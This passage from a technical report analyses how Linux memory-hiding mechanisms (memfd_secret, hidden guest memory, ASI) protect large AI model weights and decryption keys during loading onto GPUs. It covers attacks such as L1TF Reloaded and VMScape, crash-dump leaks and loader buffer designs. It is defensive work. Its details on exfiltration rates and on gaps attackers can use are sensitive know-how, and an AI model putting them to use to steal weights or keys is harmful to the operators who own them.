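Jackman blamed nearly all of the remaining slowdown on unnecessary switches to the full address space. The prototype switched whenever the processor moved from one task to another, even between threads of the same program. It also switched when zeroing a new page for a program and during copy-on-write, because copy-on-write needs two pages mapped at once and the prototype could map only one. Hildenbrand (2025), in *Re*, pointed out that only the task switches should affect the file test, and asked how large a slowdown Jackman expected in the long run.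 He also suggested that the brief mappings might let the kernel move memfd_secret pages around in RAM.

A weight loader would trigger these switches by reading files and by using new buffer memory. Each read() call on an ordinary file causes at least one switch, but the kernel can then stay in the full address space until the call ends, so larger reads can greatly reduce the number of switches. Reading the 140 GB model takes about 34 million calls at 4 KB each, but only about 8,300 at 16 MB each. The kernel also zeroes each page of the loader's buffer when the loader first touches it, which can mean one switch per page. Using large pages or reusing a small buffer reduces the number of these switches. Jackman's tests didn't include loading a model onto a GPU, so the actual slowdown could be quite different from the figures in the table.

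### Objections and merge status

Stoakes, who reviewed the August prototype, thought the general approach was sensible. He suggested that Jackman submit a minimal version for merging, switched off by default, with its limits and overhead documented. Jackman thought even a minimal version would be too much to review at once, and planned to send a sequence of smaller patch series instead.

Jackman posted the first patch series on September 24, 2025. Its 21 patches added about 1,200 lines across 36 files. They built only the restricted version of the direct map, leaving the code for switching into it for later. Hansen, one of the x86 maintainers, objected to merging a new address space that nothing used, since it was a proof of concept and had no value to users.

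The flag for sensitive memory was a separate problem because the memory-management developers were already reluctant to add flags. Hansen (2025), in *Re*, wrote that without clear agreement from Andrew Morton or Vlastimil Babka, who look after the page allocator, the approach was "dead in the water". Jackman has said he would accept another way of marking pages, and in 2024 he suggested a separate allocation function. But he expects to need some kind of marking throughout the kernel eventually, because secrets can be in almost any memory. ALLOC_UNMAPPED, his later compromise for hidden pages, doesn't meet that need because it works only inside the memory-management code.

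In his December 2025 talk, Jackman said his main challenge was dividing up the work. He had tried rewriting existing defences to resemble ASI, which worked but gave nobody a reason to merge it. The most promising route was to help the developers who were removing guest memory from the direct map, because they needed much of the same groundwork. His twelve-step roadmap began with the mermap, freetypes and the flag for hidden pages. The restricted address space came fourth, followed by the switching code and then support for guests and processes. Pausing the other hardware thread and supporting 64-bit Arm came near the end.

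In January 2026 Borislav Petkov, another x86 maintainer, reported that the September code failed to compile for him and suggested a new submission. Jackman (2026), in *Re*, apologised for the delay. He said he had got parts of the design wrong and had spent the month rewriting them, after an AI reviewer pointed out that some of his page-table code was "garbage". He said he would update the ASI flag only after finishing the flag for hidden pages.

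That preparatory work was still under review in July 2026. Jackman (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/26] mm*, calls it a "Trojan horse" that should make ASI's own changes to the allocator easy to add. The series covers the first three steps of the roadmap and contains no restricted address space. As of December 2026, Linux does not appear to have merged any of ASI's core features.

Google runs ASI in production, though as of August 2025 only for virtual machines. Its internal code manages the direct map completely differently from the public patches, and Jackman expects the internal method to cause a performance problem he can't fix as Google extends ASI to more systems. Operators outside Google have only his prototype branches, and he states in his draft documentation that ASI is incomplete and offers no security guarantees.

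## Which attacks on the host processor hiding stops

memfd_secret, hidden guest memory and ASI all work by leaving entries out of page tables. They stop an attacker who needs those entries, but do little against one who can use another mapping of the same page or create a new one. A hostile device bypasses these page tables altogether, so the attacks below all go through the host's processor.

### Reads caused by a kernel bug

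Suppose a bug in a system call lets an ordinary program read from any kernel address it supplies. Weights in memfd_secret pages have no address in the direct map. The kernel handles the call using the calling program's page tables, which don't map the weights at a user address either. An attempt to read the weights therefore fails, probably crashing the kernel.

With the same bug, the attacker could read the kernel's page tables and work out which physical pages contain the weights. But the processor can read a page only through a mapping, and a bug that only reads memory can't create one.

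This protects only the hidden pages, so the bug still exposes any plaintext or keys that have ended up elsewhere.

Hiding a guest's memory stops the same attack on the host kernel, but not on the guest's kernel, whose direct map still includes the weights. An operator could also use memfd_secret inside the guest, but then the guest's GPU driver couldn't pin the buffer. ASI doesn't help in either kernel, because the kernel switches to the full address space and completes the read.

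### L1TF Reloaded

The best evidence on transient-execution attacks comes from *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), which reports running an attack called L1TF Reloaded on both Google's and Amazon's clouds. Amazon hides guest memory from its host kernel, which Google did not do at the time.

The attack combines two old flaws. One, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), was discovered in 2018 and affects older Intel processors. It lets a guest read data from its core's level 1 cache, a small store of recently used data, even if the data belongs to the host or another guest. The other flaw is a "half-Spectre gadget", kernel code with an array bounds check that an attacker can train the processor to mispredict. The processor then loads data the attacker chose, but the code does nothing that would reveal it. Developers considered such code fairly harmless,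 and it is very common.

Both clouds already had defences against L1TF. They never ran two customers' guests on the same core at the same time, and they often cleared the level 1 cache before a guest resumed. But the host kernel could still run on one of the core's hardware threads while the attacker's guest ran on the other. Because the direct map includes every guest's memory, the attacker could make the kernel load another customer's data into the cache that the two threads share, then use L1TF to read it. Pausing the guest's other thread whenever the kernel runs would prevent this, but it is slow, and Linux developers had doubted that anyone could carry out the attack in practice.

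The researchers, most of them at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, rented entire servers with both companies' permission, so no other customer's data was at risk. The companies told them nothing about the host software. On each server, the researchers ran an attacking guest and a victim guest, and tried to steal the private key of a web server running in the victim guest.

On Google's cloud, the researchers recovered the complete key in 25 of 28 runs, in 14.2 hours on average. The times varied widely, mainly because the first search through physical memory could take from half an hour to three days. The three failed runs all failed during that search. When the researchers added guests that put a heavy load on the server's memory, disks and network, the attack succeeded in all ten runs, in 15.2 hours on average. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of work.

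On Amazon's cloud, the attack read data from the host kernel and revealed that the victim guests existed, but it couldn't read anything inside them. Amazon confirmed that it removes guest memory from the host kernel's address space.

The comparison between the two clouds is close to a controlled one, because both tests ran on Intel Skylake processors and both clouds had the same vulnerable code. The basic leak worked better on Amazon's servers, where about 95% of bytes were correct. On Google's, an undisclosed defence interfered and 50% were correct. The attack failed on Amazon only when it needed guest memory. The researchers also used the leak to check that guest memory was missing from the direct map, and found that the guests' registers were not where KVM normally saves them. The two clouds may differ in other ways that outsiders can't see, but the missing mappings are enough to explain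 the failure on Amazon.

Hiding can work even when the processor flaw remains. L1TF can still read anything in the cache of the attacker's core, but hiding prevents the kernel from bringing another guest's weights into that cache.

### Keys are at greater risk than weights

The attack read about one byte per second. At that rate, copying the 140 GB model would take more than 4,400 years, and an attack a thousand times faster would still need over four years. To copy it in 30 days, an attacker would have to read about 54,000 bytes per second.

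Reading a 32-byte master key would take about half a minute without errors. Errors slow the attack down. On Google's cloud, reading the web server's key took about 24 minutes once the researchers had found it. Most of the 14 hours went into finding the right place in memory.

The realistic danger to weights from such a slow attack is therefore that someone who already has the encrypted file steals the master key. An operator who can't hide the whole staging buffer should at least hide the key.

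### Gaps in Amazon's protection

The researchers didn't test whether guest data remained elsewhere in Amazon's host kernel, for example in kernel stacks or I/O buffers. A kernel stack is the working memory of running kernel code, and it can contain data the kernel has just handled for a guest.

Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) report in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that the kernel's own record of a victim guest was missing from the direct map, but the kernel had also mapped it in another range of addresses, where the attack eventually read it. The record contained information about the guest rather than the guest's own data. Removing a page from the direct map doesn't hide it from the kernel if the kernel has also mapped it elsewhere. The researchers left the search for other mappings of guest memory to future work and urged Amazon to publish the details of its defence.

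I/O buffers matter most for weights because the staging buffer that passes them to a device is itself an I/O buffer. If a driver copies the weights into its own buffer, that copy may be in the direct map even though the original is hidden. Hertogh and colleagues note that global I/O buffers are hard to unmap, presumably because the kernel needs them whichever guest it is working for.

Amazon may have less of a problem here than most operators. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, EC2 handles customers' I/O on separate hardware, so the data doesn't pass through host memory or the host processor's caches during processing. The researchers did not test this claim. An operator who runs hidden guests with Firecracker on an ordinary server doesn't have that hardware.

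The attack reads about one byte per second, so a short exposure leaks little data. If plaintext weights sat in an exposed buffer for one minute, an attacker who already knew the address would get about 60 bytes. If a copy stayed there all day for fast restarts, the attacker would get about 86,000 bytes. But 60 bytes is enough for a master key, so the loader should never pass one through such a buffer.

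Hiding guest memory also leaves the host kernel's own data readable, since the kernel needs that data to run. Hertogh and colleagues argue that this weakens security even if the data isn't secret. An attacker could, for example, use it to learn the kernel's randomised addresses and then exploit a separate bug to take control of the kernel, at which point hiding offers much less protection.

### Responses to the attack

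In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi stated that the attack didn't put guest data at risk on Amazon's current virtualisation system and that customers didn't need to act. The published results support this for the memory the researchers examined.

Google paid the researchers $151,515, the highest reward its cloud bug programme had ever given, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud*. Both companies also deployed the researchers' Linux patch for the vulnerable code. That patch removes one gadget, and attackers may find others. In 2020 Google tried to remove every half-Spectre gadget it could find in KVM but missed the one this attack used.

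Google then deployed ASI on its processors that have the L1TF flaw. The researchers think ASI would have prevented their attack, but they obtained their results before Google deployed it, so the results don't measure how well ASI works. In principle, ASI should stop the attack while the kernel is in the restricted address space, where other guests' memory isn't mapped.

The public version of ASI doesn't yet pause the core's other hardware thread after a switch to the full address space, and L1TF Reloaded reads the cache from that thread. An attacker could try to cause a switch and then make the kernel load the data, though clearing the branch predictor first makes this harder. Google doesn't appear to have published how its internal version handles the other thread.

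Newer Intel processors have a hardware fix for L1TF, so this attack shouldn't work on them. But cloud providers keep old machines for years. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of Amazon's 10 Intel-based general-purpose server types might run on affected processors, as might 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types. They also point to later flaws that leak data from the attacker's own core, including one that researchers disclosed in AMD processors in 2025. They expect much the same techniques to work with these flaws.

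### The claim that hiding blocks 60% of attacks

In patches for hiding guest memory, Kalyazin repeats a claim that the technique blocks roughly 60% of speculative-execution issues. In an earlier version of the series, Roy (2025), in *[PATCH v4 00/12] Direct Map Removal for guest_memfd*, cites a table in *Quarantine*, a 2023 paper by Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues, as the source.

The table lists the 27 transient-execution attacks then known on Intel processors and where each one gets its data. Roy doesn't explain how he arrived at 60%. Grouping the table's entries gives the following counts:

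| Source of the leaked data | Number of attacks | Effect of removing the kernel's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Any mapped memory | 13 | Blocks the attack if it relies on that mapping |
| Level 1 data cache | 4 | Stops the kernel from loading hidden data there |
| Other buffers inside the core | 5 | Stops the kernel from loading hidden data there |
| Registers | 3 | None |
| Components outside the core | 2 | None directly |

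The first group makes up 48% of the attacks. Adding the attacks on the level 1 cache gives 63%, which is probably how Roy reached "roughly 60%". L1TF Reloaded supports counting L1TF, at least when the attacker relies on the kernel to load the data. But by the same reasoning, the five attacks on other buffers should count too, which would bring the share to 81%.

All three figures leave out the weights that a loader's own instructions bring into the core's cache and buffers during decryption. An attacker's program that runs on the same core at the same time, or soon afterwards without a flush, may be able to read them there without involving the kernel. Hertogh and colleagues warn that data can also stay in a cache after the kernel unmaps the page. Hiding therefore works best together with flushing and rules that keep untrusted programs off the loader's core.

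Even the 13 attacks in the first group don't always depend on the kernel's mapping. The column covers any memory that the victim can legally access. If the victim is a VMM or a loader, that includes the pages it has mapped for itself.

The table was compiled to test a different defence, which runs the kernel and its guests on separate cores. It gives every attack equal weight, however practical, and leaves out AMD processors and attacks discovered since it was compiled. The 60% figure is a fair rough estimate of the share of known kinds of attack that hiding can affect, but it doesn't measure how much hiding reduces an operator's risk.

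Roy's version of the patches also skipped TLB flushes, which left the same gap. He considered it hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to know in advance which pages would later contain something valuable. That argument is stronger for keys than for weights, because in a guest that uses most of its RAM to stage a model, almost any page the attacker picked would eventually contain weights. However, the TLB holds translations for only a small number of pages, so the attacker still couldn't reach much of the model this way.

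### Attackers who control the kernel or have root

Hiding gives little protection against an attacker who can run their own code in the kernel. The plaintext is still in RAM, and the kernel has to be able to restore a page's mapping when the owner releases it, so the attacker can restore it early. This applies to both memfd_secret pages and a hidden guest's memory. Under ASI, the attacker doesn't need to create a mapping because the full address space already has one.

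Hiding is more effective against an attacker who has corrupted kernel memory but can't add code. Such attackers often link together fragments of the kernel's existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming. If the direct map is complete, one suitable fragment may be enough to read a secret. The Linux man-pages say that with memfd_secret, the attacker must find enough fragments to rebuild the missing page-table entries, which is much harder, especially when the kernel's addresses are randomised. They also say that memfd_secret can't completely guarantee that the kernel won't reach the memory.

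Root has easier ways to reach the weights, such as loading kernel code or taking control of the process that owns the pages (for a hidden guest, the VMM). An operator can restrict debuggers and allow only signed kernel code, but those are separate defences. Without them, hiding mainly stops an administrator from reading the weights by accident or with the simplest tools.

An administrator can also replace the loader before it starts. The new program could ask for the key as usual and then decrypt the weights into ordinary memory. To prevent this, the key broker would have to check what software is running before releasing the key, using a check the administrator could not fake.

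Crash dumps are another way to get the data. Many servers keep a small second kernel in reserved memory. When the main kernel crashes, the second one starts and saves the contents of RAM for debugging. The man-pages describe how memfd_secret blocks hibernation, but mention no such block for these dumps. The second kernel uses its own page tables and finds the old memory by its physical address, so it can probably capture hidden pages, including those of a hidden guest, even though the first kernel's direct map has no entries for them.

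This differs from the core dump of a single program, which leaves out memfd_secret pages. Dump tools can often leave out programs' memory, but the operator has to configure this and check that it works for hidden pages. The risk is greater because a blocked attack can cause a crash. If an attempt to read a hidden page through a kernel bug stops the kernel, the second kernel might write the weights or the master key to disk. An ordinary program shouldn't be able to read the resulting file, but an administrator can, and so can anyone who later gets hold of the disk. On a server that handles valuable weights, the safest choice is to turn these dumps off.

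### Attacks through the process that owns the memory

None of the three mechanisms stops an attacker who has taken over the serving process. The process needs a working mapping to decrypt the weights, so it can read them at full speed. It could send out all 140 GB over a 10 Gb/s network connection in about two minutes. The loader can reduce this risk by erasing its keys and staging buffer as soon as the GPU has the weights. An attacker who takes over the process after that has to find another copy.

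An attacker may not need to run code inside the process. In VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, a malicious guest influences branch predictions so that its virtual machine monitor (VMM) speculatively reads the VMM's own memory. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the researchers read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. They found and extracted a disk-encryption key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes), with QEMU unmodified and in its default configuration.

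The attack uses QEMU's own mappings, so hiding guest memory doesn't stop it. At 32 bytes per second, copying the 140 GB model would still take about 139 years, so keys are again the more likely target.

A guest normally has its own VMM process, so VMScape doesn't give it direct access to the memory of other guests. The attack is more dangerous when a guest contains programs that don't trust each other. *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that an ordinary program in the guest may be able to attack the guest's kernel through the hypervisor. Such a program might use QEMU to read the keys of a serving process in the same guest. Using memfd_secret inside the guest wouldn't help, because it changes the guest's page tables but not QEMU's mapping of the guest's RAM.

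The remedy is to clear the branch predictor, which Linux now does after a guest has run and before its VMM runs again. Linux skips this flush if the guest resumes without the VMM running in between. With SMT on, complete protection also requires a processor setting that stops one hardware thread from influencing the other's predictions. The documentation lists all AMD Zen processors and several Intel generations as affected, including many recent enough for current GPU servers. ASI's clean-up rules include the same flush.

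A loader that runs directly on the host faces a similar threat from other programs. memfd_secret keeps its pages out of the kernel's direct map, but a hostile program could try to influence the loader's branch predictions. The *Quarantine* table shows that, by default, Linux clears the branch predictor only selectively against this type of attack, because clearing it every time is slow. An operator can avoid much of the risk by not running untrusted programs on the server that loads the weights.

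The table below covers only hidden or sensitive pages, not copies of the same data elsewhere. For ASI, it describes the public design, with SMT off.

| Attack | memfd_secret | Hidden guest memory | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel bug that reads a chosen address | Stopped | Stopped in the host kernel, unaffected in the guest's | Unaffected |
| Speculative read through the kernel's direct map | Stopped | Stopped in the host kernel, unaffected in the guest's | Stopped in the restricted address space, hindered in the full one |
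| Speculative read through the owner's or VMM's mapping | Unaffected | Unaffected | Hindered by clearing the branch predictor |
| Attacker's own code in the kernel, or root | Slightly hindered | Slightly hindered | Unaffected |
| Attacker's code in the serving process | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

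## Copying weights from hidden pages to a GPU

A GPU can normally copy data at full speed only from pinned memory, and Linux does not allow hidden pages to be pinned. Therefore, on most servers the plaintext has to pass through ordinary memory, which the kernel can read, to reach the GPU. A loader can limit how much plaintext is there at once and how long it stays. It can also keep the decryption key hidden throughout, because the GPU never needs it.

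### Why NVIDIA's driver can't pin hidden pages

CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, distinguishes pinned memory from pageable memory, which the usual allocation functions supply. According to NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory*, a program can allocate a new pinned buffer with cudaMallocHost or pin existing memory with cudaHostRegister. A loader with a memfd_secret buffer would need cudaHostRegister.

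*Pinned memory* (ezyang, 2026) estimates that copies over PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its GPUs, typically run two to three times as fast from pinned memory as from unpinned memory. Copies from pinned memory can also run in the background while the program does something else.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver but not of the CUDA library that runs inside the process. In version 555 of the driver, a function in *os-mlock.c* pins a program's memory. It passes the address range to the kernel's pin_user_pages and, on x86, requests a long-term pin. If the kernel pins fewer pages than requested, the driver releases those pages and returns an error.

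A second function in that file handles ranges that belong to a device instead of ordinary RAM. It accepts a range only if the physical pages are contiguous and the kernel has marked the range as either device memory or a VM_PFNMAP mapping. A memfd_secret mapping has neither mark, so this function should also reject a hidden buffer.

The driver pins pages using the slower of the kernel's two methods, so the 2024 bug in the faster method shouldn't have let the driver pin hidden pages.

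No one appears to have published a test of cudaHostRegister on memfd_secret memory, so this conclusion rests on the code. An unrelated kernel bug that made pinning fail suggests that a loader would get an "invalid argument" error from CUDA. In Linux 6.11, drivers could no longer pin more than 2 GB in one call, because the pinning code needed a single array that was too large for the kernel's usual allocator. Hubbard posted a fix in October 2024, after a customer noticed the problem. A user on NVIDIA's forum reported in *cudaMallocHost with large memory failed with invalid argument* that a program could pin 1 GB and 2 GB but not 3 GB. The kernel log contained a message that matches one in the driver's device-memory function, which the driver had apparently tried after pinning failed. A vLLM user who got the same message, in *cudaMallocHost issues*, traced it to the 6.11 bug.

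The device-memory function might offer a way around the refusal. An operator could reserve a contiguous block of RAM at boot, keep it out of the direct map, and write a small kernel driver that maps it into the loader as device memory. NVIDIA's driver might then accept the block without pinning it. However, according to a comment in the code, this function is only for uncached memory, which the processor reads slowly. The function also relies on kernel lookups that drivers can't use in some kernel versions. The idea is untested, so operators can't rely on it yet.

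All of this applies only to NVIDIA's driver. AMD's driver has its own code for giving a GPU access to a program's memory, so an operator with AMD hardware would have to test it separately.

### The driver's own buffer

A loader can instead pass its hidden buffer to cudaMemcpy, CUDA's ordinary copy function, as pageable memory. NVIDIA's *API synchronization behavior* sets out what happens next:

1. The driver waits for the GPU to finish the work already in its queue.
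2. The driver copies the data from the program's buffer into staging memory.
3. The GPU reads the staging memory by DMA. The function can return to the program before this finishes.

This should work with hidden pages because the second step needs only the process's own addresses. The CUDA library can read the buffer with ordinary instructions, as the loader can. If the kernel driver did the copying, it could use the routines that let read() and write() access a hidden buffer.

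The staging memory appears to be small. An answer in *Does pageable memory have higher memory consumption than pinned memory?*, on NVIDIA's forum, describes a fixed-size buffer that the driver allocates once and keeps until the driver is unloaded. The driver splits larger transfers into pieces that fit. The answerer vaguely remembered measuring about 4 MB several years earlier, and thought there might be one buffer per GPU or one for each direction. With a single 4 MB buffer, the driver would copy the 140 GB model in about 33,000 pieces.

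The closed-source CUDA library controls where this buffer comes from, but both likely sources are in the direct map. The library may allocate memory in the process and have the driver pin it, as the 2 GB failures suggest cudaMallocHost does. The kernel does not allow hidden memory to be pinned, so this memory would have to be in the direct map. Or the library may get memory from the kernel driver. NVIDIA's *nv-vm.c* normally allocates this memory with the kernel's page allocator and stores each page's kernel address, which is its address in the direct map. For uncached memory, the driver changes the caching settings in the direct map but leaves the pages mapped there.

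Where the buffer is allocated matters more under address-space isolation (ASI), which would protect a buffer allocated in the process but not one from the kernel driver's general memory.

Small tensors may take another route. ezyang (2026) notes in *Host-to-device syncs are bad too* that for pageable copies below about 64 KB, the CUDA library may put the data directly into the buffer that holds commands for the GPU. A vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes only 16 KB, so it could end up there. The loader has no documented way to erase either this command buffer or the staging buffer.

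### Two loaders for the 140 GB model

A loader has more control if it pins its own buffer. To compare designs, this section assumes that one processor thread can decrypt, copy or overwrite memory at 10 GB/s, that the GPU reads pinned memory at 50 GB/s, and that the loader does one thing at a time. The speeds are illustrative.

The first loader pins a 140 GB buffer and decrypts the whole model into it, which takes 14 seconds. The GPU then reads the buffer in 2.8 seconds, and the loader spends another 14 seconds overwriting it with zeros. If it overwrites the weights in the order it decrypted them, each byte is in the direct map for 16.8 seconds.

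In the discussion of Hubbard's fix, the kernel developer Christoph Hellwig called pinning this much memory "completely insane" and wanted an upper limit. Gunthorpe replied that some customers deliberately pin nearly all the RAM of a dedicated server. PyTorch can waste a lot of memory because by default it rounds each pinned allocation up to the next power of two. A single 140 GB buffer is slightly larger than 128 GiB, so it would occupy 256 GiB, or about 275 GB. ezyang describes a setting that turns off rounding for large buffers. One vLLM feature avoids the rounding by calling cudaHostRegister directly.

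The second loader has a 1 GiB hidden buffer and a 64 MB pinned one. It decrypts 1 GiB of weights into the hidden buffer, then copies them into the pinned buffer 64 MB at a time. The GPU reads each piece before the loader overwrites it with the next. Filling the pinned buffer takes about 6.7 milliseconds and the GPU takes another 1.3 to read it, so each byte is exposed for about 8 milliseconds. After every sixteenth piece, the loader clears the pinned buffer so that no plaintext stays there while it decrypts the next 1 GiB.

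The second loader exposes about 2,100 times less plaintext at once, and each byte for about 2,100 times less time, but the processor has to copy all 140 GB once more. On these assumptions, the extra copy adds little to the total time because each new piece overwrites the last, so the loader avoids the long wipe at the end.

But most of the benefit comes from the small pinned buffer. A third loader could decrypt 64 MB at a time straight into the pinned buffer, with no hidden buffer for weights at all:

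| | Whole model pinned | Small hidden and pinned buffers | Small pinned buffer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most plaintext in the direct map at once | 140 GB | 64 MB | 64 MB |
| Time each byte stays there | 16.8 s | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| Extra copying by the processor | None | 140 GB | None |
| Total time with one thread | 30.8 s | 31.7 s | 16.8 s |

The second loader's total excludes the time to hide its 1 GiB buffer, which is between 0.13 and 5.2 seconds under the earlier assumptions. The third loader is simpler and faster, and exposes no more plaintext than the second.

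A hidden buffer is still useful if plaintext weights must stay in host memory before the GPU can read them. For example, the loader may have to check a tensor for tampering or rearrange it for several GPUs, and a single tensor may be much larger than 64 MB. If the loader can process the weights as a continuous stream, hiding them has very little benefit.

With more threads, the loader could use two pinned buffers and fill one while the GPU reads the other. This would expose up to 128 MB at once, still less than a thousandth of the model.

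### Attackers who read repeatedly

All of the model's weights pass through the small buffer during a load, so an attacker who can read the buffer often enough can collect the whole model. To keep up with the third loader, the attacker would have to copy 64 MB every 8 milliseconds, or about 8.3 GB/s. An attacker might come close to that rate by exploiting, on several cores at once, a kernel bug that copies large blocks.

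Suppose a slower bug returns 8 bytes per call and each call takes a microsecond, so the attacker reads 8 MB/s. During one load, they could read about 130 MB from the third loader's small buffer, or about 250 MB from the first loader's 140 GB buffer, which contains plaintext for longer. The small buffer therefore only halves what this attacker gets per load, even though it exposes far less at once. If the attacker could choose different parts each time, they would need roughly 1,000 loads to collect the model from the small buffer and nearly 600 from the large one.

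A small buffer can be easier to attack, because the attacker only has to find one place in memory. The driver's staging buffer may stay at the same address through many loads. A loader could allocate new pages for its pinned buffer before each load, but this takes extra time and probably only delays an attacker who can search memory quickly.

The small buffer gives much better protection against an attacker who can read memory only once, because they get at most 64 MB of plaintext. It also avoids leaving a plaintext copy in RAM between loads. If an operator kept all 140 GB in RAM as plaintext for fast restarts, the 8 MB/s attacker could copy the whole model in less than five hours.

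The operator could instead keep the encrypted file in RAM and decrypt it at each restart. This avoids the disk read, but decryption still takes 14 seconds at 10 GB/s. Several threads could reduce that to a few seconds, though a restart would probably still be slower than the 0.4 seconds FlashBoot takes when the weights are already staged in plaintext.

### Erasing the pinned buffers

Plaintext can stay in a pinned buffer long after a program has finished with it. When a program deletes a pinned tensor, PyTorch keeps the memory for later use. ezyang gives a short test that allocates 256 MiB of pinned memory, deletes the tensor and then checks PyTorch's records. PyTorch still owns all 256 MiB, and the pages stay pinned. ezyang found that PyTorch, vLLM and Megatron (NVIDIA's training framework) keep their pinned buffers until the process exits, because pinning new memory takes milliseconds.

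Freeing the tensor doesn't overwrite the weights, so they can stay readable through the direct map until another tensor reuses the space. PyTorch's empty_host_cache function returns unused pinned memory to the operating system, but the loader should overwrite the buffer before calling it. NVIDIA's kernel driver also frees memory it allocated itself without overwriting it (*nv-vm.c*).

The loader has to wait until CUDA reports that a copy is complete before clearing the buffer or filling it with the next piece of the weights. A background copy from pinned memory can still be running after the CUDA function has returned. If the loader writes zeros during the copy, the GPU receives damaged weights and CUDA reports no error.

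A pinned buffer that the loader owns is much easier to erase reliably than the driver's staging buffer. The loader could try to erase the staging buffer by sending 64 MB of zeros to the GPU through another pageable copy, which would overwrite a single 4 MB buffer sixteen times. But NVIDIA doesn't document how many staging buffers there are or how the driver chooses between them, and it warns programmers not to rely on undocumented behaviour.

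Weights can also return to host memory after loading. The vLLM user in *cudaMallocHost issues* was testing vLLM's sleep function, which moves a model from the GPU to pinned host memory to free the GPU for other work. This puts the plaintext back in the direct map, possibly for hours. To protect the weights, an operator should instead discard them from the GPU and reload them from the encrypted file.

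### Hiding the key

The GPU doesn't use the decryption key, so the loader never has to pin it. The key can stay in a single memfd_secret page from when it arrives until the load ends. Hiding one page adds little overhead.

If an attacker already has the encrypted file but reads memory as slowly as L1TF Reloaded did, the key is the only practical target. Hiding the key blocks this attack if it depends on the direct map, while hiding the weights makes little difference.

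A small pinned buffer also needs a hidden key to be effective. Suppose an attacker has no copy of the file but can capture everything in the direct map at one instant, shortly before the GPU reads the last of the weights. The encrypted file is probably still in the page cache, so the capture includes all 140 GB of ciphertext. What the attacker can recover depends on both the buffer and the key:

| | Key in ordinary memory | Key in a hidden page |
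|---|---|---|
| Whole model in pinned memory | Whole model | Whole model |
| Small pinned buffer | Whole model, after decrypting the file | At most 64 MB |

The operator needs to both hide the key and keep the plaintext buffer small, because an attacker can decrypt the file if the key is exposed, or read the weights directly if the capture contains all the plaintext. Hiding the weights in a large memfd_secret buffer before they reach the pinned buffer doesn't change any of these results.

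The loader also has to protect any keys it derives from the master key. In the CryptoTensors format, each tensor has its own key, so an attacker who reads one key from the decryption library's working memory can decrypt only that tensor. But if the loader unlocks every tensor key at the start and keeps them in ordinary memory, the attacker can recover the whole model without the master key. The loader can avoid this by unlocking each key in the hidden page just before using it.

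A fast attacker who reads the pinned buffer throughout the load doesn't need any keys to get the weights. But hiding the key takes much less work than hiding the weights, and protects far more against a one-time capture or a slow attacker who has the encrypted file.

### GPUs that use the process's page tables

Some machines may not need a pinned buffer. In NVIDIA's Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems, a link called NVLink-C2C connects the company's Arm processors to its GPUs. These GPUs support Address Translation Services (ATS), which lets them use the process's virtual addresses. According to NVIDIA's *Unified Memory*, when such a GPU reads ordinary host memory, it uses the page-table entry that the processor created for the process.

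Hidden pages have normal entries in the process's page tables, so in principle the GPU should be able to read them without pinning. NVIDIA's documentation partly supports this with an example in which a GPU reads from a file that the process has mapped. NVIDIA says the example also applies to files held in memory, but doesn't mention memfd_secret files, which are a special case.

Experiments on a GB200, a Grace Blackwell system, suggest that ordinary CUDA copies already work this way. ezyang reports that for pageable copies above 64 KB, the GPU appeared to read straight from the process's virtual addresses, without a staging buffer. AI models ran the experiments, and ezyang presents the result as a best guess about closed software. The result differs from NVIDIA's general description of pageable copies, but both can be right because a GPU on an ordinary PCIe link doesn't have ATS.

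If a page has no entry in the process's page table yet, the kernel has to handle a page fault while the GPU waits. ezyang puts the delay at around 3 milliseconds per gigabyte, or about 0.4 seconds for 140 GB. A loader would avoid most of these faults because it has already written to every page. Avoiding them could also matter because a driver that needs a missing page might request it through one of the pinning functions, which would refuse a hidden page.

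If the GPU can read hidden pages directly, a large hidden buffer becomes much more useful, because the plaintext would never have to enter the direct map, even if the whole model had to be held in host memory. The kernel would still have to hide every page, but Arm systems can use 64 KB pages instead of 4 KB ones, which would reduce the number of pages for 140 GB from about 34 million to 2.1 million. An operator would also need a kernel with the October 2024 fix for Arm machines on which memfd_secret silently left pages in the direct map.

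A memfd_secret buffer would suit a single copy into GPU memory better than repeated reads by the GPU. NVIDIA warns that when a program uses a large area of host memory, small pages cause many GPU TLB misses, which slow the program considerably. memfd_secret always uses the kernel's basic page size, so it can't use huge pages to avoid this.

Linux has a similar feature for PCIe GPUs called heterogeneous memory management (HMM). It needs a fairly recent GPU, NVIDIA's open kernel driver version 535 or later, and Linux 6.1.24, 6.2.11, or 6.3 or later. The processor and GPU have separate page tables, which software keeps consistent. When the GPU accesses a page in host memory, it raises a page fault, and the driver normally moves the page to the GPU.

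Hidden pages fit this design less well because the kernel won't move them. The driver might leave the page in host memory and add its physical address to the GPU's page table, which wouldn't require the direct map. Hubbard explained in the 2024 discussion that only older GPUs, which can't retry an access after a page fault, need pinned memory for this. That explanation doesn't establish whether the driver accepts a memfd_secret page, or whether the kernel rejects it at some other point.

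No one appears to have published a test of hidden pages with either ATS or HMM. *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (2024) studied six applications on Grace Hopper, but with ordinary memory and CUDA managed memory.

An operator could check whether a GPU can read hidden pages directly by adapting NVIDIA's example of a GPU program that prints the first eight characters of a mapped file. The test would replace the file with a memfd_secret buffer containing some text, and give the GPU program the buffer's address. This is a better test than copying the buffer with cudaMemcpy, which could produce the right result by sending the data through a staging buffer. If the GPU prints the text, it can read at least that hidden page directly. The operator should then repeat the test with a buffer of realistic size, and with the kernel and driver versions that will run on the server.

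## What devices and GPU memory still expose

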